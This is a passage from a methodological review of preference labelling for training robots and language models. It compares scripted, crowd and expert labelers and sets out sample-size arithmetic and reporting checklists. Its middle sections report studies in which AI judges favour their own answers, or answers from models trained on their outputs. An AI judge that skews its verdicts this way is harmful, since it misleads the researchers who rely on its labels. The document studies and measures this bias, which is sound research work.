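The first round is the cleanest comparison, because the robot had not yet learned anything about its task and both kinds of labeler judged the same pairs. In that round, the crowd's labels gave better policies on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd labeling some pairs as ties, which the scripted teacher never did, and the results for the four-legged robot in *B-Pref* are consistent with this explanation. Averaged over the whole labelling period, however, the two sources were almost equal.

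The crowd and the scripted teacher gave the same label to 71% of the first-round pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Ties from the crowd counted as mismatches. Running had the lowest agreement but the smallest difference in policy scores, so a low match with the true reward doesn't necessarily mean labels are bad for training.

After the last round, the scripted labels were ahead on every task, and by 35 points out of 100 on standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the goal. But agreement within the crowd rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, and was strongest for standing. If people couldn't tell the clips apart, we would expect scattered answers or many ties.

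Random slips are an even less likely cause. If each person were independently wrong on 30% of pairs, the majority of 50 would be wrong on fewer than 1%. The crowd may instead have shared an idea of good standing that differed from what the reward function measured. The researchers scored every policy with the function that had produced the scripted labels, so policies trained on the crowd's labels would score lower even if the crowd's idea was reasonable. They also noticed that a robot trained with crowd labels to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once, so the task description evidently left room for interpretation.

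High agreement also didn't help identify which labels to train on. The researchers used the first-round labels to compare the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least and a random 100.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random selection did better on standing and walking, and the difference on running was within one standard deviation. Perhaps the pairs that everyone agrees on are so obvious that a reward model learns little from them. In *B-Pref*, choosing queries on which the reward models were uncertain led to more ties than other selection methods, but also to better policies.

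### What scripted results can support

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that researchers can use scripted labels to develop methods and test their components, but that findings about final performance may not hold with human labelers. This matters because many studies report the score at the end of training, where the gap was largest.

The experiment gives less support for using scripted labels to choose between methods. It used only one learning method, so it could not test whether the method that works best with a scripted teacher also works best with people. In Shin and colleagues' small maze study, choosing queries by disagreement lost its advantage when people gave the labels, but the number of available queries had also changed.

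In 2026, Luu and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained policies on recorded behaviour. Across seven datasets, policies averaged 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the difference came from one walking dataset, where the score fell from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human ones. Without that dataset, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9.

Four people from outside robotics labelled four robot-arm tasks, on which the average success rate was 67.2% with their labels and 67.6% with scripted ones. For the three walking and hopping datasets, Luu and colleagues reused the labels that Kim and colleagues had given as authors, and the average score was 86.5 with those labels and 93.4 with scripted ones. The tasks differed and one dataset accounts for most of the drop, so these results don't show that outsiders label better than authors. On that dataset, a policy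 trained with every reward set to zero scored 100.7, so the reward learned from the human labels probably made the policy worse.

The comparison also leaves out the Hopper dataset on which scripted labels had failed, which makes the scripted teacher look better than it otherwise might.

### How often AI judges agree with people

A scripted teacher needs a reward function, so it can't label tasks that lack one, such as choosing between two summaries or two pieces of advice. For these tasks, researchers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that provides the preference labels.

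AI judges now match human labels on roughly 80% of pairs in some tasks. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains a system to act as a caregiver, a judge matched the majority of three people on 81.3% of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.64. In *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for searching mathematical texts, a judge matched people on 78.0% of 200 pairs. Agreement was 86.3% for items at least 50 places apart in the final ranking.

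Two people often agree with each other no more than that. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, cites a 2023 finding that people gave the same label about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when they didn't.

A judge looks better when it is compared with a majority than with one person, because a majority is more reliable. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, while the judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time. If each majority came from three people who made independent errors, another person would match it about 59% of the time, which is a fairer baseline for the judge than 56.0%. The researchers also removed one person at a time and checked how well that person and the judge each matched the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84.1% of comparisons.

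An AI judge that gives the same answers every time can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel. Adding more judges may not help much, because their errors can be related. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight judges on answers that contained advertising, and five of them agreed more strongly with one another than with the other three. The majority vote of all eight was less accurate than a single small model trained on human preferences. AI judges can also agree with one group of people more than another. In MultiPref, three judges agreed slightly more with crowd workers than with experts.

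An AI judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs can still be biased towards one of the methods being compared. If people prefer each of two methods in 50 of 100 pairs, and all 20 of the judge's disagreements favor the same method, that method's win rate will be 70% instead of 50%.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

When an AI judge compares its own answers with another model's, its disagreements with human labelers are likely to favor its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better.

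Some studies therefore look only at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse. But a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and may vote for its own by guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own inferior answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

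They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured with the older method. In 44% of the experiments, the judge had no bias or was biased against itself. About half of the results remained statistically significant.

The bias that remained was sometimes large. On a set of general requests, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers. Among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, this gap was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest, 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. The older measure fell from 49.8% for the smallest model to 22.3% for the largest. If the trend continues in today's much larger models, the most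 biased judges would score as the least biased on the older measure.

This condition is quite uncertain, because the trend comes from one family of models on one dataset. Three other language models, not people, decided which answers on that dataset were inferior. The control may also subtract too much. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work that links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. If some of the replacement answers came from closely related models, they may also have been familiar to the judge, and the subtraction would hide part of the bias.

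In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, models ranked their own answers higher than other models did, but the study has no such control. A model that has learned a false medical claim may both write it and approve it, without favoring its own style. Either cause would make a comparison unfair in much the same way.

### Judges related to the training data

A judge can also favour a system trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the large models judge contests between these "students".

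Their score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The researchers calculate this for both students and take the mean.

| Judges and their students | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
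|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 27.9% would mean one judge gave a student a 64% win rate and the other gave it 36%, so changing the judge would reverse the study's conclusion.

Because one student's win is the other's loss, the score shows how far two judges differ, but not which is biased. All four large scores involve Gemini. Either Gemini strongly favoured its own students, or GPT-4o and Llama judged so similarly that neither favoured its own students over the other's. Human labels for the same contests could help distinguish between these explanations.

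The effect was stronger when more of a student's training data came from the related model, and it was especially strong on subjective questions. Li and colleagues suspect that students inherit habits of style, format and wording that the judge already favors. They also expect bias when the judge and the source of the data are different versions of one model, or when one learned from the other.

### How an AI judge resembles an author

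An author who labels their own method's outputs is in much the same position as GPT-4o judging its student model. Both are used to the style of one of the methods being compared, and hiding the methods' names doesn't change that.

An AI judge's connection to one arm of a comparison can be harder to discover than an author's, because authors are named on the paper but most developers don't disclose their models' training data. A team could use a judge related to its own system without knowing it.

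AI judges differ from author labelers in other respects. Researchers can show an AI judge the same pair in both orders, reword its instructions, or replace it with a model from another company and rerun the whole evaluation in an afternoon. They can also repeat Roytburg and colleagues' control with substitute answers. An author can't forget having built the method and may remember their earlier answers when they label the same queries again.

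Using an AI judge also removes the motive a human labeler may have to stop a run early or relabel a disappointing result. The authors who choose the judge still have a motive to favor their method, and they can easily switch to a judge that does. Suppose an author's method and a competing method are equally good, and different judges' win rates for the author's method vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An author who tries five judges and reports the highest win rate can expect it to be about 56%, even if none of the judges is related to either method.

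## Which labelers does each kind of claim need, and how many?

The right labeler depends on what the label is supposed to prove. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* separates three roles that papers often confuse.

In the extension role, labelers answer as the system's designers would, because the designers don't have time to judge every case. If the designers think a label is wrong, they can overrule it. In the evidence role, labels help establish something that doesn't depend on the designers, such as whether a dose is safe or what a community finds offensive, so designers who disagree with a label have a reason to reconsider. In the authority role, labelers decide on behalf of a population how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of whom they represent, not because they are right. The paper argues that a lone labeler can't have this standing. The authority role requires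 a random or representative group, and probably designers who have agreed to accept the group's decision.

The labelers' role determines which quality checks make sense. When labelers extend the designers' judgment, researchers can test them against the designers' own answers. Inter-rater agreement is a suitable check there and on questions of fact, because people ought to converge in both cases. Neither check suits a study of a community's tastes, which can properly differ from person to person.

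### Studies that mix the roles

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* interprets the 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues mainly as an example of extension. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech for different groups, which makes more sense if the applicants know something the researchers don't. Their instructions told labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whose idea of harm to apply.

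The paper cites as evidence a 2022 study in which Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd" but also discussed hard cases with their crowd workers in a shared chat channel. This mixed the researchers' judgement into the workers'. According to the paper, though, it may have been a practical necessity.

These inconsistencies seem fairly minor. The paper suggests that unclear roles may partly explain low agreement between labelers, but it doesn't test this. It calls for experiments on how instructions affect labelers.

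The question of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election, one of the paper's examples, fits both evidence and authority. Who won is a matter of fact, which suggests evidence, but the paper assigns the question to authority because the public has a legitimate interest in what chatbots say about political disputes. A labeler who prefers a refusal to an answer that correctly names the winner may doubt the result, or may accept it and want chatbots to stay out of politics. Either way, the label counts as a vote on how chatbots should behave. As evidence about the election, it is mistaken if the labeler doubts the result and irrelevant if they accept it.

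Nobody can tell afterwards which role such a label played. Researchers would have to ask separately whether the answer is accurate and whether a chatbot should give it. This fits the paper's general advice to split labelling into separate dimensions, but it also means the scheme works better for planning a study than for sorting existing labels.

A labeler's authority rarely matters in a research paper, because the results bind nobody. It matters much more whether the labels extend the labeler's own judgment or serve as evidence about other people's. Authors who label their own robot's backflips are the clearest case of extension. They decide what they want, so they can hardly be wrong about it, except by accident. The same labels are much weaker as evidence about other people, for example if the paper uses them to claim that users prefer the new method.

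### Matching labelers to claims

The table shows which labelers are enough for five common claims.

| Claim | Authors | Crowd workers | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method can learn this behaviour | Enough, if readers can check the result | Enough | Enough, but rarely worth the cost |
| It beats a baseline when people give the labels | Not enough if each method generates its own queries | Enough, if written instructions can explain the task | Needed only if the task requires their knowledge |
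| Untrained people can use it | Not enough | Enough, if they get only the help real users would get | Not enough |
| Its outputs are correct in a specialised field | Not enough, even if qualified | Not enough | Enough, if independent of the team |
| Its outputs suit a population | Not enough | Enough only if they represent that population | Not enough, unless experts are the population |

A single success that readers can check, such as the double backflip, supports the first claim no matter who gave the labels. A comparison with a baseline is fair only if both methods get labels of similar quality, so it needs labelers who don't care which method wins. If authors train both methods on the same set of their own labels, the comparison is fairer, but the result applies only to labels like theirs.

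When researchers test whether untrained people can use a method, their results apply only to people who get the same help as the participants. Yuan and colleagues' results, for example, cover people who have studied five worked examples. Excluding participants also limits the results. If a team discards a third of its participants, it has shown only that the method works for the other two-thirds.

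Judging correctness in a specialised field requires both knowledge and independence. A physician who helped build a medical chatbot has the knowledge but also has a reason to judge its borderline answers leniently, so several outside physicians are a better choice.

Experts and users are easy to confuse. *SPHERE* (2025), a form for describing evaluations of systems that people work with, records experts and users separately. For a tutoring system aimed at students, a teacher is an expert but not an intended user. Journalists who test a tool for journalists are both. For a general-purpose system, *SPHERE* accepts anyone as a user, including crowd workers and PhD students. That seems too loose for a claim about a population, because a few doctoral students from the researchers' own laboratory would count as users.

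Claims about a population also tend to need the most people. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) uses listeners' choices between pairs of recordings to rank systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. Reproducing the full evaluation's ranking with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 typically took 100 to 200 listeners, depending on the number of systems. With seven systems, a ranking can meet that target with one pair of neighbours swapped (0.96) but not with two separate pairs swapped (0.93). The scores took more listeners to settle than the order did, so small differences between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

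### Why more runs can't replace more people

Repeating training on one set of labels, as in Kim and colleagues' eight runs, averages out random variation in training, but the labelers' habits affect every run.

Suppose each labeler provides labels for both methods, and the researchers train both methods m times for each labeler. In run j with labeler i, the new method's measured advantage is

d_ij = δ + L_i + e_ij

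Here δ is the average advantage across everyone to whom the claim applies. L_i is how much labeler i's labels raise or lower it, with standard deviation σ_L, and e_ij is the chance variation between runs, with standard deviation σ_e. The average over n labelers has the variance

σ_L²/n + σ_e²/(nm)

Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding labelers shrinks both. The table uses illustrative values of σ_L = 8 and σ_e = 12 points. One run here means training both methods once.

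| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One author, 20 runs | 64 + 7.2 = 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Five labelers, one run each | 12.8 + 28.8 = 41.6 | 6.4 |
| Twenty labelers, one run each | 3.2 + 7.2 = 10.4 | 3.2 |

Five people with one run each give a more precise answer than one author with 20 runs, and they use a quarter of the computing. But the author's result would look more precise in print, because the spread between the author's runs reflects only e. The error bar would be √7.2, or 2.7 points, so a 10-point advantage would seem to be 3.7 standard errors from zero when it is really 1.2.

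The formula assumes that the labelers are a random sample of the people the claim is about, that they work independently, and that runs vary by the same amount whoever does the labeling. Authors violate the first assumption, and because their L probably leans towards their own method, even 8.4 is too optimistic. Workers who all misread the same instruction violate the second. If all the runs reuse one person's set of labels, L also includes that person's careless mistakes and mood that day.

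For a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more labelers always gives a more precise estimate, but each additional labeler costs money to recruit and teach. If that cost is c_L and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per labeler is about (σ_e/σ_L) × √(c_L/c_r). With the values above and c_L four times c_r, this gives three runs per labeler.

The same arithmetic applies to evaluation labels. Suppose two methods are closely matched, and people's personal win rates for one of them vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8 points. If four people judge 500 pairs each, they provide 2,000 labels. Treating those labels as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but the actual standard error is about 4.2. If 40 people judge 50 pairs each, they provide the same number of labels, and the standard error falls to 1.7.

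*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this mistake distorts significance tests. The researchers resampled real safety and toxicity ratings to simulate two models, one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. In one dataset, the same 123 people had rated all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when the researchers drew raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout.

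In another dataset, the same people had rated online comments in batches of 20. On four of eight measures, keeping those batches together raised the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result from 500 to 2,500. The exact numbers won't carry over to preference labels, because these were ratings and the models were simulated. But researchers who collect preference labels also usually have each person judge many items.

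Taranovic and colleagues avoided the problem when they tested their method, PAWS, with human labels. Ten people who weren't authors each compared 50 pairs for each of two robot-arm tasks. The researchers trained every method ten times, each time on a different person's labels, so the error bars reflect differences between people as well as randomness in training. On door opening, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86.0% of the time, against 76.9% for Preference Transformer, the closest competing method. On button pressing, PAWS led Preference Transformer by at most two points, well within the error bars.

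The statistical analysis was weaker than the design. Each person's labels trained every method, so the researchers could have compared the methods person by person, but they used Welch's t-test, which is meant for unrelated groups. The door-opening lead over Preference Transformer was significant under a milder correction for their 24 comparisons but not under the strictest one. A person-by-person test might have given a clearer answer.

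### A complete design for two methods

Suppose a team wants to show that, with labels from untrained people, its new method teaches a simulated robot to walk better than a baseline does. Each method generates its own queries as it learns, so the two can't share labels. The team judges the finished policies by a simulator score that it hides from both methods.

**Number of people.** The team decides that a 10-point difference would matter. With one run per person, the sample size depends only on the combined spread, which is √(8² + 12²), or 14.4 points, for the values above. Twenty people then give slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference at the usual 5% level. The team would estimate the spread from a small pilot and leave the pilot's results out of the main analysis. A pilot of four or five people gives only a rough estimate, so the team should ideally recruit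 a few more people than calculated.

*PainterBench* (2026) also uses a pilot, to decide how many people should rate each drawing. The pilot covers 30 drawings and estimates ρ, the correlation between two people's ratings. The target is an average rating with a reliability of 0.75, which takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ people, rounded up. An earlier collection of drawings had a ρ of 0.39, which would require five people. This calculation doesn't determine how many different people the whole study needs.

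Twenty labelers would be a lot by past standards. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers with human evaluations and found a median of three evaluators per study. In the example, three labelers with one run each would give a standard error of 8.3, about the same as one author with 20 runs.

Someone outside the research team recruits labelers through a platform such as Prolific and excludes roboticists and anyone who knows the authors. The team pays by the hour so that labelers don't earn more by rushing.

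Every labeler reads the same page of instructions and labels ten practice pairs from old recordings that neither method produced. They get feedback only where a written rule settles the answer, such as "a robot that falls loses". Correcting their taste in walking styles would teach them to label according to the authors' preferences instead of their own.

Over ten sessions, each person gives 200 labels to one run of the new method and 200 to one run of the baseline. Software interleaves the queries, hides their source and randomises which segment appears on the left. Another 40 queries, 20 from each method, are repeats from earlier sessions with the sides swapped. The answers to these repeats are used to measure consistency, not for training. If people contradict themselves more often on one method's queries, those queries are probably harder to judge, which would be a weakness of the method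 rather than a bias in the experiment.

Labelers can answer "equal", which counts as half a vote for each segment, or "can't tell". A "can't tell" answer uses up one of the 200 queries, and the software doesn't replace it, so a method that produces confusing queries gets fewer usable labels.

**Exclusions and stopping.** Labelers judge ten obvious pairs, also from old recordings, as an attention check. The main analysis leaves out anyone who gets two or more wrong, along with both of their runs, and the next recruit takes their place. The person who decides exclusions doesn't see any scores. Excluded people still finish their sessions, so the team can report the result with and without them. Every run stops after the same number of training steps, and if one run crashes, the team restarts both.

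**Analysis.** For each person, the team subtracts the baseline's final score from the new method's. This gives 20 differences, even if the people provided thousands of labels. If the differences average 8 points with a standard deviation of 14.4, the standard error is 3.2 and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. The team doesn't have to estimate σ_L and σ_e separately, because the standard deviation of the differences already includes both.

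Each person makes 450 judgements, which take under 40 minutes at five seconds each. Even if the team pays each person for three hours to cover practice and waiting, 20 people at $15 an hour cost $900 before platform fees and replacements. If a task has no hidden score, the team would also need a second group to compare the finished policies, because the first group may prefer the ones trained to their own taste.

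The team should write all these rules down before the first recruit starts. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for describing human evaluations that also works for this purpose. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can fill in most of it before a study begins.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge most labelling arrangements from a few facts:

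- how many people gave the training labels and the evaluation labels, and how many labels each person gave
- each labeler's relation to the authors (author, colleague, student, acquaintance or stranger), and what they knew about the task
- the instructions, practice and pay
- whether labelers knew which method produced a query, and the order in which they saw the queries
- the number of ties, skipped queries, exclusions and repeated runs for each method
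- whether the error bars cover different labelers or only different training runs
- which rules the team fixed before seeing any results

Current checklists cover only part of this. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers submitted without its checklist, although authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. Authors are expected to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. Papers that involve crowdsourcing or human subjects are also expected to include the full instructions, screenshots and details of pay, and to report any ethics approval. None of the checklist's 16 questions covers whether the labelers were authors or knew which method they were judging. A team that did all its own labeling could reasonably answer that the questions about crowdsourcing and human subjects don't apply.

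ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for papers on language processing, is a little harder to avoid because it asks about "human annotators" in general. It covers their instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and demographics, and asks whether a result comes from a single run or an average. It doesn't ask whether the annotators wrote the paper, though an honest account of recruitment would show whether they did.

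Shimorina and Belz's form requires researchers to tick whether the evaluators include any of the authors, whether the authors already knew the evaluators, and whether the evaluators are experts and are paid. Belz and Thomson (2024) revised the form in *HEDS 3.0* so that different teams would complete it more consistently. Neither conference checklist requires the form.
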